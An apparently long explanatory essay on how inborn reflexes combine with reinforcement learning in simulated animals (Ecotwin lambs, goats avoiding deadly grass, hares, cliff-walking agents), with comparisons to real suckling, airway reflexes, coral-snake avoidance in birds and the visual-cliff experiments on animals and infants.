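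Across many countries and farming systems, about 15 percent of lambs die, a figure that has barely changed in 40 years. Up to half of the deaths before weaning occur on the day of birth. Dwyer and colleagues report that lambs that stand and suck sooner are more likely to survive. Lambs from sires or breeding lines with good survival also do both sooner. A lamb's vigor and sucking ability are moderately heritable, so selection can act on them, much as evolution is meant to act on the reflex network in Ecotwin.

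It is harder to tell how many late lambs die because they suck late. A difficult birth or a low birth weight can slow a lamb down and also endanger it in other ways. *Balancing Prolificacy and Lamb Meat Production* notes that twins and triplets tend to stand and suck later than single lambs, and there is less colostrum for each of them. *Behaviour of twin- and triplet-born lambs and their dam* reports no link between how soon lambs sucked and their survival to weaning. But its observations began three hours after birth, when most healthy lambs would already have had their first milk, so they provide little evidence about the first hour. *Lamb behaviours in the first three hours postnatal in the Kivircik breed* covers that early period and finds that lambs that sucked sooner were heavier later on, though this is also only a correlation.

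Nowak, Lévy and colleagues (2021), in *Neonatal Suckling, Oxytocin, and Early Infant Attachment to the Mother*, imposed the delay themselves by covering the udders of some ewes with a thin, silky material for the first two, four or six hours after birth. The lambs could smell their mothers and feel their warmth, but could not suck. After removing the cover, the researchers guided each lamb to the teat until it could drink by itself. Later they placed each lamb in a pen with its mother on one side and an unfamiliar ewe on the other, and measured how long it spent near each.

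At 12 hours old, lambs that had always had access to the udder clearly preferred their mothers. Lambs whose access had been delayed did not, even when the delay had lasted only two hours. In most cases they still lacked a clear preference at 24 hours, but by 72 hours they preferred their mothers as well. Sucking released the hormone oxytocin in two-week-old lambs, while contact with the mother without sucking did not. A drug that blocked oxytocin during the first four hours of life weakened the preference at 24 hours.

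An early suck therefore feeds the lamb and starts the process by which it learns who its mother is. For a lamb on its own in a field, two days of confusion could be dangerous, since other ewes normally refuse to feed it. The model lamb's policy could also learn from an early suck, because sucking by reflex raises the lamb's glucose and so produces a reward. As with the frog, however, what the policy learns depends on whether the program credits the reward to the reflex or to the action the policy had chosen at the time.

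Real sucking is also more flexible than the model's single connection. Human babies turn their heads toward a touch on the cheek only when they are hungry and someone else touches them. They suck in a rhythm that adjusts to the nipple and the amount of liquid, and after about three weeks of breastfeeding they move to the nipple without searching. The head-turning reflex disappears at around four months. The model lamb would suck whenever something touched the sensor in its mouth, even with a full stomach, and would still do so as an adult.

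### Holding the breath and guarding the airway

Strannegård and colleagues compare the lamb's negative reflex to the diving reflex. When cold water wets the face and nostrils of an air-breathing animal, the animal holds its breath, its heart slows, and the blood vessels in its limbs narrow. This sends more of the blood, and the oxygen in it, to the heart and brain. The human heart slows by 10 to 25 percent, while a seal's can drop from about 125 beats per minute to as few as 10 on a long dive.

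The diving reflex is negative for breathing and positive for the blood vessels, which it contracts. The model lamb has only the negative part. Holding its breath does not reduce its oxygen use, so it runs out of oxygen sooner than an animal whose heart slows. A designer could add a positive reflex that slows the heart when the face is wet, but would also have to make oxygen use depend on heart rate.

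A separate reflex, the laryngeal chemoreflex, keeps liquid out of the lungs. When liquid reaches receptors in the lining of the larynx (the voice box, at the top of the windpipe), the larynx closes, breathing stops and the heart slows. Biniwale, Ramanathan and Minoo (2024), in *Should nasal respiratory support in preterm infants be tailored for physiologic maturity?*, name milk and stomach juices among the triggers. This reflex is closer than the diving reflex to the purpose of the model lamb's negative connection, because a lamb is much more likely to get liquid in its throat while feeding than to fall into a stream.

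*Investigating the complexity of respiratory patterns during the laryngeal chemoreflex* divides the response into two parts. Some reactions, such as the breathing pause and slower heart rate, conserve oxygen but do not remove the liquid. Swallowing and coughing clear it so that breathing can start again. Newborns mostly swallow and stop breathing, and coughing becomes more prominent as animals mature.

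The model lamb lacks the reactions that clear the liquid, which could cause trouble even during an ordinary meal. Suppose the sensor that blocks inhaling sits in the throat. The lamb has the teat in its mouth and milk in its throat, and its policy chooses to inhale:

(1, −1, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0).

The lamb sucks and does not breathe, which is right for one tick. But sucking brings more milk into the throat, and the milk keeps inhaling blocked. Unless something else removes the milk, the lamb could go on drinking until it ran out of oxygen. Connecting the throat sensor to a fourth action, swallowing, would solve this. The reflex network would force a swallow and block inhaling in the same tick, and the lamb could breathe once its throat was clear.

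### When the protective reflex does harm

Even a normal laryngeal reflex lowers blood oxygen. *Moderate Hyperbilirubinemia Alters Neonatal Cardiorespiratory Control and Induces Inflammation* reports that in six newborn control animals, the reflex caused an average of two breathing pauses, and blood oxygen fell by 14 percent. Five others with moderately raised bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, had a weaker reflex, with no breathing pauses and a 6 percent fall in oxygen, although in groups this small the difference in oxygen may be due to chance. The weaker reflex may have reduced their loss of oxygen, but it could also have left their lungs less protected.

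The pause may sometimes last too long. *Distribution of Fos-Like Immunoreactivity, Catecholaminergic and Serotoninergic Neurons* describes severe breathing pauses from a prolonged laryngeal reflex as one suspected factor in sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. A baby that brings up a little milk while asleep could set off the reflex and then fail to start breathing again. On a widely cited model of the syndrome, the reflex would be an outside stress that is fatal only to a baby who is already vulnerable and at a critical stage of development.

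The evidence comes largely from animals, and *Animal Models for Assessment of Infection and Inflammation* summarizes several of the experiments. In newborn rabbits, simulated reflux of stomach contents caused breathing pauses. In piglets, a mildly acidic liquid produced normal protective responses, both under sedation and in natural sleep. But when researchers raised the body temperature of piglets, the reflex lasted longer, and heated piglets that had been exposed to nicotine before birth recovered from it less well. Researchers had surgically disconnected the brains of the piglets in the heating experiments, so their responses may differ from those of intact animals. The experiments show that the same circuit can respond very differently when the body is too warm, but they don't prove that the reflex kills human infants.

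The model lamb could not reproduce this failure. Its reflex network has no memory and responds only to current sensor readings, so the block on inhaling ends at the first tick without liquid. To simulate a pause in breathing that continues after the liquid is gone, a designer would have to give the reflex a duration that varies with something like body temperature.

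## The goats and the deadly grass

Strannegård and colleagues also simulated negative reflexes in the paper that describes the lamb, using goats in a field where one kind of grass is deadly. This is the only experiment in their 2020 and 2021 papers in which animats with a useful reflex compete with animats without it.

The field has three kinds of grass. Green grass is good for the goats, yellow grass is bad but not deadly, and red grass kills them. A goat can carry up to four genes, named after colors. The red, yellow and green genes each produce a reflex that stops the goat from eating grass of that color, even if its policy strongly favors eating. The blue gene does nothing, which makes it a useful benchmark. If the number of goats with the blue gene changes, the cause must be luck or the other genes those goats carry.

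Strannegård and colleagues first gave the goats random policies and trained them by reinforcement learning. Then they let the goats reproduce sexually and pass on their genes, with occasional mutations.

| Gene | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blocks eating deadly grass | Came to dominate the herd |
| Yellow | Blocks eating bad grass | No clear advantage over blue |
| Green | Blocks eating good grass | Kept dying out and returning by mutation |
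| Blue | None | Benchmark |

The paper presents these results as a graph of the number of goats with each gene. Its text gives no counts or percentages, so the result is a ranking of the genes, not a measure of how much each one helped.

Strannegård and colleagues conclude that reflexes combined with reinforcement learning work better than reinforcement learning alone when the surroundings contain lethal dangers, because "avoiding lethal food cannot be learned during a goat's life". They see no advantage in a reflex when a mistake is not lethal, because the goat can learn the same behavior.

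They also note that the red gene never took over completely, and attribute this to goats being able to carry several genes. That explains why the blue gene could survive alongside the red one, but not why some goats had no red gene, since a goat can carry both. Mutation is a more likely cause, if it can remove genes as well as add them.

### Why red spread and yellow did not

Suppose a goat without the red gene eats red grass at a fraction *p* of its encounters with it. Its chance of surviving *n* encounters is

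(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 5 percent, the chance of surviving 20 encounters is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

| Chance of eating red grass at each encounter | Survives 20 encounters | Survives 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 0 (red gene) | 100% | 100% |

With a difference this large, the gene spreads through a herd quickly. If every goat meets 20 red patches before it is old enough to reproduce, goats with the gene are 2.8 times as likely to reach that age as goats that eat red grass in 5 percent of encounters. The ratio of goats with the gene to goats without it therefore grows by a factor of 2.8 each generation. If the gene started in 1 percent of the herd, it would reach 99 percent in nine generations.

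Yellow grass is different because the goat survives its mistake and can correct its policy, though only gradually. The goats learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, a master's thesis by Palak (2026) supervised by Strannegård, describes how this limit works. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the old one, and gives no further credit for changes that take this ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

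If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a common setting, a goat that eats yellow grass in 5 percent of encounters would eat it in about 4 percent after one update and would need about eleven updates to get below half a percent. If it met 20 yellow patches between updates, it would eat an average of one patch before the first update, 0.8 before the next, and only about five in its whole life.

A yellow gene would give the goat a small advantage by saving it those five bad meals. If that made a goat 1 percent more likely to reproduce, the gene would take more than 900 generations to spread from 1 percent of the herd to 99 percent.

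Luck would easily hide an advantage this small. In a herd of 50 goats, a gene that has no effect and starts in a quarter of the animals has a 25 percent chance of eventually taking over, if there is no further mutation. A 1 percent advantage raises that chance to about 35 percent. Telling these two cases apart reliably would take well over a hundred runs, and Strannegård and colleagues report one. Their result for the yellow gene is consistent with either no advantage or a modest one.

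The green gene does the most harm because it keeps a goat from the only food that is good for it. The goat's policy may learn that green grass is nourishing, but it cannot override the block. Mutation would still bring the gene back from time to time. If 1 in 100 newborn goats gained the green gene by mutation, and all of them died before reproducing, a herd with 100 births per generation would have no goats with the gene in 37 percent of generations. The gene would come and go much as it did in the simulation.

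### What one run leaves open

The success of the red gene is much less likely to be luck, because its advantage is so large. It is also predictable from the rules, and Strannegård and colleagues call it expected. The simulation adds evidence that, even after training, the goats' policies still led them to eat red grass often enough for blocking it to matter.

How often the goats ate red grass depends on that training, and the paper does not report whether they encountered any during it. If they did, and if one goat's death could change the policies of others, the herd might have started with a strong aversion to red grass. If the goats had a 0.1 percent chance of eating it, the red gene would need about 460 generations to spread as far as it does in nine generations when the chance is 5 percent.

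The goats' genomes also encode the policy network, so mutation could in principle produce a goat whose policy avoided red grass from birth. The red gene has the same effect in one step, whereas a network might need several coordinated changes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a ready-made reflex is better than slowly adjusting a network, which is narrower than the claim that reflexes are better than learning.

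The designers supplied the switch ready-made because they had already decided that a goat might need to avoid grass of a particular color. Four genes, each present or absent, allow only 16 combinations, and evolution had to select a good one. It did not have to find the link between color and poison, or the right response, which is not to eat. Finding these is a much harder search, and other simulations of evolution and learning have attempted versions of it.

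Sexual reproduction complicates the comparison between genes. When a goat with the red gene does well, its other genes spread too. If the first successful goats happened to carry both red and blue, the number of blue genes would rise for a while even though blue does nothing. Repeated runs would average out such accidents, as would separate herds, some with the red gene available and some without.

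The experiment also did not test goats that had reflexes but could not learn. A goat that never ate red or yellow grass and always ate green would do well in this field without a policy for choosing food, although it would still have to find the grass. The results therefore support adding a reflex to a learner, but they do not show that learning helped the goats choose food.

For further details, the paper refers to "Combining Reflexes and Reinforcement Learning in Evolving Ecosystems for Artificial Animals", a master's thesis by Hans Glimmerfors and Victor Skoglund, two of the paper's authors. The paper itself omits the size of the herd, the number of goats that started with each gene, the amount of each grass, the mutation rate, the length of the run and the causes of death. Without these, readers cannot work out how large the red gene's advantage was.

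The way the grass grows could also affect how useful the red gene is. In their 2023 paper on a later version of Ecotwin, Strannegård and colleagues mention that grass in the thesis spreads through its roots to neighboring ground. If it did so in the goats' field, a herd with the red gene would graze the green grass and leave the red grass to spread. Goats without the gene would then meet deadly grass more often, so the gene would become more useful as it became more common, though the herd as a whole would have less to eat.

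A useful further test would be to swap the colors halfway through a run, so that green grass became poisonous and red grass nutritious. The red gene would then keep its carriers away from the only good food without protecting them from the poison. Survival would depend on the green gene, which was fatal before the swap. The mutations that kept reintroducing the green gene killed a few goats in each generation, but they would also give the herd a chance to adapt.

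### Hares that learn from other hares' deaths

The claim that a goat cannot learn to avoid lethal food applies only within a single life. In the 2021 model, each goat has its own policy network, which stops learning when the goat dies. The hares that Strannegård and colleagues simulated in 2023 have no reflex to keep them out of the deadly sea, but they share a policy network that can keep learning after a hare drowns.

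A hare receives a map of the 31-by-31-meter area around it, with the sea marked. It first trained on an island only 50 meters wide, bounded by the sea, so the danger was present from the start.

Suppose 60 hares share a network that takes them into the water at 5 percent of their encounters with it. If each hare meets the water once, three will drown on average, and training can use those deaths to make the fatal step less likely for every later hare. Other goats can't learn from the death of a goat that eats red grass, because nothing it learned outlives it.

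What the network learns from a death depends on the reward. The hares' reward is the change in utility, and the 2023 paper describes no separate penalty for dying. Death just stops the rewards, which is a loss for a hare about to eat but can be a gain for one about to starve.

A young hare starts with 2 units each of glucose and hydration, and loses at least 0.001 of each per step. Under the utility formula given earlier, its utility falls from about 2.2 to 0 if it never finds food or water. Its rewards over its life then add up to −2.2, compared with 0 if it drowns at once. The model discounts later rewards by 1 percent per step, which reduces the loss from slow starvation to about 0.07. The first patch of grass is worth 0.29, so by this rough calculation staying alive is better than drowning only if the hare expects to reach a patch within about 145 steps.

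Lindgren and Olsson (2022) appear to have seen this happen in *Navigation in Three-Dimensional Ecosystem Models*. They trained an earlier version of the hares on a model of the same Swedish island, also with the change in happiness as the reward. Hares put straight into the final environment seemed to walk into the water to escape future negative rewards. They did better when they began training with plenty of food and water, which became scarcer in later stages. In a simpler task, Lindgren and Olsson had given a penalty of −1 for entering the water, as large as the reward for finding food.

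Another solution is a reward that never goes negative. The sheep and wolves in Palak's simulation also die if they step into water, but one of the two rewards tested gives them a point for every step they survive. A longer life then always brings a higher total, so an animal can never gain by drowning.

Palak also compared leaving dead animals in the training data as rows of zeros with having them reappear at once on a random free square. With five networks trained each way, those whose animals reappeared leveled off after about 2 million steps, while the others were still improving after 4 million. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). It probably arose because the network learns nothing from a dead animal's blank observations. Comparing by steps somewhat overstates the advantage of reappearing, because each step takes longer to compute when more animals are alive.

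Palak describes this as a stand-in for the adaptation of a species, not as learning by an individual sheep. The network stops changing once training is over, so a sheep that then turns away from water is following a response that was fixed before it was born. This is very close to a negative reflex, except that a reflex network can set the probability of an action to exactly zero, while a trained policy that still chooses partly at random may only make it small. Even if the chance of stepping into the water were 0.1 percent per encounter, a sheep would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand encounters.

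A network that has stopped learning also cannot respond to new dangers. Lindgren and Olsson added a road to the island after training, and gradually raised the chance that touching it would kill a hare. The deaths could not change the network, so later hares were no more careful. In five similar runs, Strannegård and colleagues found that the population could withstand a 20 percent risk of death for hares crossing the road, because new births made up for the losses. If that risk applied to each crossing, a hare that crossed five times had only a one in three chance of surviving. A population can therefore stay stable even when each animal in it faces a serious danger. The goat graph might not show such a danger either, because it only counts living goats.

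The hares show that a simulated animal can acquire a lifesaving aversion without a reflex circuit, but earlier animals have to die first. A designer can accept such losses more easily in a simulator than with expensive robots. Strannegård and colleagues trained their animals instead of evolving them because they considered it very challenging, both conceptually and technically, to simulate the evolution of a nervous system together with the rest of the body.

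### Birds and coral snakes

Real predators face a version of the red grass problem when they hunt snakes. The venom of a true coral snake can kill a small bird or mammal within minutes. Many other snakes in the American tropics have similar rings of red, yellow and black, and some are harmless. One explanation is that the harmless snakes benefit from looking like a dangerous one, which works only if predators avoid the pattern.

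The zoologist Wolfgang Wickler objected that a predator killed by its first coral snake could not learn to avoid the next one. He suggested that predators learn from ringed snakes with milder venom, and that the deadly coral snakes are protected because they resemble the milder ones. Similarly, a goat could learn from yellow grass to avoid red grass if the two looked alike and the goat generalized from one to the other. Wickler's argument fails if predators avoid the pattern from birth.

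Susan M. Smith (1975) tested this in *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator* with turquoise-browed motmots, birds that eat lizards and probably small snakes. She took nine chicks, 6 to 20 days old, from four broods in Costa Rica and raised them until they could catch their own prey. Motmots nest in burrows, so the chicks had had no chance to see a coral snake.

Smith then placed painted wooden cylinders, 8.2 centimeters long and 1 centimeter thick, on the floor of each brood's cage and counted pecks for five minutes. One pattern had yellow and red rings like a coral snake's, another had stripes of the same colors and width, and a third had green and blue rings. She painted some cylinders all over and others only on the third at one end.

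| Pattern | Pecks at fully painted cylinder | Share of pecks at the painted end of a partly painted cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and red rings | 0 | 15% |
| Yellow and red stripes | 60 | 47% |
| Green and blue rings | 89 | 67% |

When the birds saw the cylinder with yellow and red rings all over, they flew to the opposite upper corner of the cage, and many gave alarm calls. Only one came near it by choice, landing about 10 centimeters away twice and leaving immediately both times. The birds pecked without hesitation at plain red and plain yellow cylinders, and the other patterns show that rings alone did not frighten them either, so they were reacting to the combination of colors and rings.

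The partly painted cylinders show how precise the aversion was. When one end had yellow and red rings, the birds aimed 80 percent of their pecks at the other end. When it had either of the other two patterns, they pecked most at the painted end. A motmot in the wild might see only part of a snake among fallen leaves, and the bird could be bitten if it attacked that part.

The experiment was small, and the birds were tested in their broods, so one bird's alarm could have frightened its siblings. The four broods are therefore a safer count of independent cases than the nine birds. But no brood attacked the fully ringed cylinder, and the birds pecked readily at the others, so the result is hard to explain as general fear of new objects. Smith also thought the birds were unlikely to have mistaken the cylinder for a wasp, because adult motmots eat wasps without apparent difficulty.

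Wickler's alternative does not fit this population well either. Two kinds of ringed snake live in the part of Costa Rica where the chicks came from, and Smith thought the venom of either could probably kill a motmot. There was apparently no milder ringed snake that the birds could safely learn from.

The red gene only stops the goats from eating, while the motmots held back from pecking, flew away and gave alarm calls. Smith showed that the motmots' aversion is inborn, since they had it before any experience with snakes. She did not test whether experience could weaken it, so it may not be a reflex in the strict sense of a link that learning never changes.

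An inborn aversion also has a drawback, because it makes a bird pass up harmless prey. Greene and McDiarmid (1981), in *Coral snake mimicry*, found that the color patterns of several harmless or mildly venomous snakes vary from region to region along with those of highly venomous ones, over hundreds of miles, which they took as strong evidence of mimicry. In the goats' field, any goat with the red gene would likewise avoid a nourishing plant that happened to turn red.

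That protection lasts only as long as predators have a reason to avoid the pattern. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes a study by David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig, which found that harmless kingsnakes were protected by their resemblance to coral snakes only where coral snakes also lived. Predators elsewhere may never have evolved the aversion, or they may have learned that ringed snakes are good to eat. A herd of goats could similarly lose its red gene if the red grass disappeared, because the gene would then give no more advantage than the blue one.

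## The cliff: random moves beside a fatal drop

Red grass kills a goat that has not learned to avoid it, but a cliff can kill even an agent that has learned exactly where the edge is, if the agent keeps making random moves beside it.

The standard example is cliff walking, a task from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid 4 cells high and 12 cells wide. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between these corners are the cliff. Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, so the agent does best by taking as few steps as possible. A step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

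The shortest path takes 13 steps: one up, 11 to the right along the edge, and one down to the goal. Walking one row higher adds two steps.

### The short path and the detour

The textbook's section on *Q-learning* compares two learning methods on this grid. Both choose an action at random 10 percent of the time. The first, Q-learning, is the method behind the frog animat's learning rule. After each step it corrects its estimate toward

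reward + best estimate at the new position.

The second method, Sarsa, corrects toward

reward + estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

The task has no discounting, so later rewards count in full.

The goal is 11 steps from the cell above the first cliff cell, so Q-learning comes to value that cell at −11. The next cell up is 12 steps away and gets −12. Q-learning calculates these values as if the agent would always take the best action from then on, even though it still moves at random 10 percent of the time. The agent therefore learns to walk along the edge.

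A random move goes down one time in four, so at each step along the edge the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of falling. Its chance of falling at least once in ten such steps is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

The start is also next to the cliff, and the possibility of a random step to the right from there raises the chance of falling to about 24 percent per attempt. (This calculation ignores random moves up or left, which change the path slightly.) The agent starts again after each fall, so it falls about three times for every ten walks it completes and loses roughly 30 points per completed walk.

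Sarsa includes the random moves in its estimates. A 2.5 percent chance of losing 100 points takes an average of 2.5 points off each step along the edge, or 25 points over ten steps. One row higher, the agent falls only if it makes two random steps down in succession, which happens in about 0.6 percent of walks, and the detour adds only two steps. Sutton and Barto report that Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward during learning than Q-learning, although Q-learning finds the better path.

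They add that both methods would end up on the short path if the rate of random moves gradually fell to zero. At a rate of 1 percent, an agent on the edge would fall in about 2.5 percent of walks.

### If the fall is fatal

In the textbook task, the agent loses points and time when it falls but keeps everything it has learned. Suppose instead that the first fall kills it. An agent that has already learned the short path but still explores 10 percent of the time has only a 6 percent chance of surviving ten walks.

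Most agents would die before learning the path. If all estimates start out equal, the agent picks its first move at random, and one of the four moves takes it off the cliff. Sarsa would not help, because it learns to take the detour from the −100 it received for earlier falls, and this agent dies at its first fall. Lowering the exploration rate over time has a similar problem, because the agent must survive the early period when the rate is still high.

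A negative reflex prevents all falls by blocking any step into the cliff. As in the 2021 model, if the policy selects a blocked action, the agent stands still for that tick. A random step toward the cliff now loses the agent one point. The short path is therefore safe, which removes the reason for Sarsa to learn a different path from Q-learning.

The reflex also changes what the agent learns. At the cell above the first cliff cell, Q-learning values a step to the right at −11. A blocked step down wastes a tick and leaves the agent where it was, so its value is −12. The agent learns that stepping down is slightly wasteful but never learns that it is deadly. If a designer removed the reflex after training and left exploration on, the agent would go back to falling at the old rate.

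All of this assumes that the reflex responds to the right thing. Small changes in what it blocks have large effects:

| What the reflex blocks | Chance of a fall | Shortest route to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% per walk | 13 steps |
| Steps down into the cliff | 2.5% per walk | 13 steps |
| Any step into the cliff | 0 | 13 steps |
| Any step into the cliff or a cell next to it | 0 | None |
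| Every step down | 2.5%, at the start | None |

The second reflex covers all ten cells along the edge but not the step to the right from the starting cell. Because of this one gap, the agent has only an 8 percent chance of surviving a hundred walks.

The fourth reflex prevents the agent from ever entering the goal, even though it looks like a sensible precaution. It pushes the agent onto a detour one row up, which would be tolerable if the goal weren't also next to the cliff.

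The last reflex is the crudest. It is too broad because it blocks the step down into the goal, and the agent can enter the goal only from above because the cell to the goal's left is cliff. An agent that had learned the route before acquiring this reflex would walk to the cell above the goal and stay there, choosing to step down at every tick and losing a point each time. More learning would not free it, because the policy cannot override a block. The reflex is also too narrow, because it does not block the fatal step to the right at the start.

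The designer of this grid can use the map to decide where the reflex should fire. But an outdoor robot has to tell a cliff from a curb, a staircase or a dark patch of ground, and if the same reflex fires for all of them, the robot could get stuck at a doorstep.

### The mountain goat's other remedy

In 2020, Strannegård and colleagues proposed a different solution. They pointed out that random exploration could be disastrous for real animals: a mountain goat that makes a random move might fall to its death. Their refined policy never picks an action purely at random. It gives every action a score and always takes the one with the highest:

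score(*a*) = the lowest value, over all needs *h*, of [*i*(*h*) + *γ* × *Q*(*h*, *a*) + *π* × (*random* − *s*(*h*))].

Here *i*(*h*) is the current level of need *h*, and *γ* discounts *Q*(*h*, *a*), the learned estimate of how action *a* will affect that need. The rest is an exploration bonus, which contains a new random number between 0 and 1 for each action, minus *s*(*h*), the recent change in the need. The constant *π*, also between 0 and 1, weights the bonus.

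The frog already scored its actions by the need they served worst, but it ignored those scores whenever it explored. The new rule makes exploration part of the score, so an action that is excellent for one need but disastrous for another still counts as disastrous.

Suppose a goat on a ledge has an energy level of 0.5 and an integrity level of 0.9, where integrity is the model's measure of freedom from pain. Let *γ* be 1 and *π* be 0.2, and assume both needs have been steady. The goat can graze, which it expects to raise energy by 0.1, or step forward over the edge, which it expects to lower integrity by 0.8. Grazing scores at least 0.6, the energy level it would lead to. Stepping forward scores at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the goat will never step off, whatever random numbers are drawn. Under the older policy, with 10 percent exploration and two actions to choose from, it would step off 5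 percent of the time.

A goat that has never encountered a drop estimates zero for stepping forward, because the model uses zero when no stored pattern matches the situation. The worst need is then energy, at 0.5, and the bonus raises the score for stepping forward to between 0.5 and 0.7. Grazing scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the two ranges overlap, the goat steps forward one time in eight. In this example, the refined policy is more dangerous at an unfamiliar cliff than the random exploration it was meant to replace.

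The protection therefore depends on the goat having a low estimate for stepping over an edge before it takes a fatal step. It might get one by surviving a fall from a low ledge, if it treats the high ledge as the same kind of place. It might also be born with one, because in the 2020 model the genotype, which describes the animat at birth, can include estimates as well as reflexes. However, nothing a goat learns during its life enters its genotype, so an inborn estimate would have to come from a designer or from evolution, just as a reflex would.

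Even a goat with the right estimate is safe only if *π* is small. If *π* were 1, the bonus could add a full point to the integrity score of the fatal step, and the goat would sometimes take it.

The refined policy also lets animats try new combinations of movements, because otherwise a gazelle calf might never learn to run. If the estimate for a new combination starts at zero, as the estimates for the frog's actions did, a goat that has learned not to step over the edge still knows nothing about jumping and stepping at the same time.

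Another problem is that *s*(*h*) doesn't make an animal explore more when its present strategy is failing, which is what Strannegård and colleagues wanted. Their example is a lamprey, a fish that attaches itself to a host and sucks its blood, and that should look for a new host only when the old one dies. Because *s*(*h*) is the same for every action, in an animal with only one need it raises or lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect which action the animal chooses. In an animal with several needs, it raises the score of whichever need has been falling, so that need is less likely to count as the worst. A goat that had just hurt itself would take slightly less account of further injury. Multiplying the random number by a factor that grows as things get worse would come closer to the behaviour they describe.

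Strannegård and colleagues did not test either remedy, the reflex or the refined policy, at a cliff.

### Newborn animals at the edge

Psychologists have used an apparatus called the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk made famous in 1960, to study whether real animals need to learn about drops. A sheet of strong glass lies on either side of a central board. On the shallow side, a checkered pattern lies directly under the glass, and on the deep side the same pattern is several feet below. An animal on the board sees a sharp drop on the deep side, but the glass keeps it from falling.

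Gibson and Walk tested chicks, lambs and young goats less than 24 hours old. According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment*, none of them crossed to the deep side. When the experimenters put the animals there, the animals froze, and they did not learn that the glass was safe by standing on it.

*The Visual Cliff* (Gibson and Walk, *Scientific American*, 1960) is best known for its tests of 36 infants between 6 and 14 months old, whose mothers called them from each side in turn. Of the 27 infants who left the central board, only three went onto the deep side. According to the summary that accompanied the article, all species tested by then seemed to avoid a sharp drop "as soon as they can move about".

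That summary is well founded for the goat kids and lambs, which were too young to have learned much about heights. *Gibson's work, an extended reply to Helmholtz* (2017) describes their avoidance of drops at birth as evidence that they did not need visual experience. The human infants were a weaker test because all were already old enough to crawl and might have learned about drops in the weeks before.

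The behavior of newborn lambs and kids looks more like a block on one action, the step over an edge, than an inborn punishment for being near a drop. *How we know what babies know* reports that they showed fear only when someone put them on the deep glass, where they stood with their front legs rigid and their hind legs limp. When free to choose, they calmly explored the shallow side and peered over the edge. An inborn punishment for being near the drop, like the smell of wolf for the simulated deer, should have kept them away from the edge. However, a punishment that started only at the last moment could produce the same behavior.

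The visual cliff also shows a drawback of a sensor that detects something slightly different from the danger. The young goats responded to the sight of a drop, even though the glass would have held them. Goats seldom encounter strong glass over a drop in nature, so this error does them little harm.

Results from other species are more mixed. The first animals tested on the visual cliff were rats, as *The Visual Cliff's Forgotten Menagerie* (2015) points out. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side even though they had never seen a drop, but they had already had plenty of practice at walking.

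Adult mice behave similarly. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* describes tests in which researchers placed male mice on small raised platforms for up to half an hour. Most climbed or jumped off platforms lower than 5 centimeters, but very few left platforms higher than 10 centimeters. In the dark, mice with no experience of the platform trembled and moved about to the same extent at every height, so the response depends on sight. However, these mice too had walked before.

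Kittens need more than visual experience to learn to recognize a drop. Held and Hein (1963) studied ten pairs of kittens in which one kitten moved itself about and the other was moved passively, with equivalent visual stimulation. According to the abstract on SciSpace, the active kittens later told the two sides of the visual cliff apart normally, but the passive ones failed to.

On this evidence, avoidance of drops looks inborn in chicks, young goats and lambs, and probably in rats and mice. In cats and humans it seems to need practice at moving. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) separates species whose young can move about soon after birth from those whose young are helpless at first. A goat can reach a ledge on its first day, before it has had time to learn about ledges, while a human baby spends months in places where adults put it.

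### What crawling teaches

The main evidence on human infants comes from comparing babies of the same age who have crawled for different lengths of time. Adolph cites a 1984 study by Bertenthal, Campos and Barrett of infants between 7.5 and 8.5 months old. Of those with an average of 11 days' crawling experience, 35 percent avoided the deep side of the visual cliff, compared with 65 percent of those with 41 days.

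Babies can see depth well before this. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. They stretched out their arms to meet the surface when an adult lowered them toward the shallow side, but not when lowered toward the deep side. They could therefore tell the difference, but they showed no sign of minding the drop. Mothers report that new crawlers will plunge off a bed or a changing table if nobody stops them, but hold back two to four weeks later.

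Early crawlers may differ from late crawlers in other ways, so these comparisons cannot prove that crawling itself is the cause. Dahl and colleagues, whose work Anderson and colleagues summarize, therefore randomly assigned babies who could not yet crawl to two groups. One group learned to drive a small powered cart by pulling a joystick, and the other got no such training. Afterward, the drivers were warier of heights, even though they had not crawled. Their hearts sped up more on the deep side than on the shallow side, and this difference was larger than in the other babies.

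Anderson and colleagues attribute this to what babies see as they move. When a baby moves forward under its own control, the surroundings stream past at the edges of its view, and it comes to rely on this flow for balance. At a drop, the nearest surfaces are suddenly far away, so the flow almost disappears and the baby feels unsteady. In Dahl's experiment, the cart made babies warier only to the extent that it had made them more responsive to this flow. Early results from another experiment also support the explanation. Experienced crawlers were more willing to cross the deep side between boldly patterned walls, which restore some of the flow, than between plain white ones.

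If this is right, babies become wary of drops mainly by moving around on safe ground, and falls contribute little. Anderson and colleagues find at most a weak relation between a baby's history of falls and its avoidance of heights. A simulated agent might learn the same caution by practicing where it is safe, which is how the twitching legs in the experiment by Marques and colleagues acquired their stretch reflex.

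Babies seem to learn little from falling, at least in the short run. Adolph tested 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of a real gap, 76 centimeters deep and up to 90 wide, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Each baby reached for a toy across the gap, sometimes sitting and sometimes crawling. They had been able to sit for an average of 104 days and crawl for 45. On gaps that were too wide for them, they fell in 19 percent of trials when sitting and 61 percent when crawling. Six tried to crawl across every gap. When babies faced the same gap immediately after a fall, they tried again 88 percent of the time.

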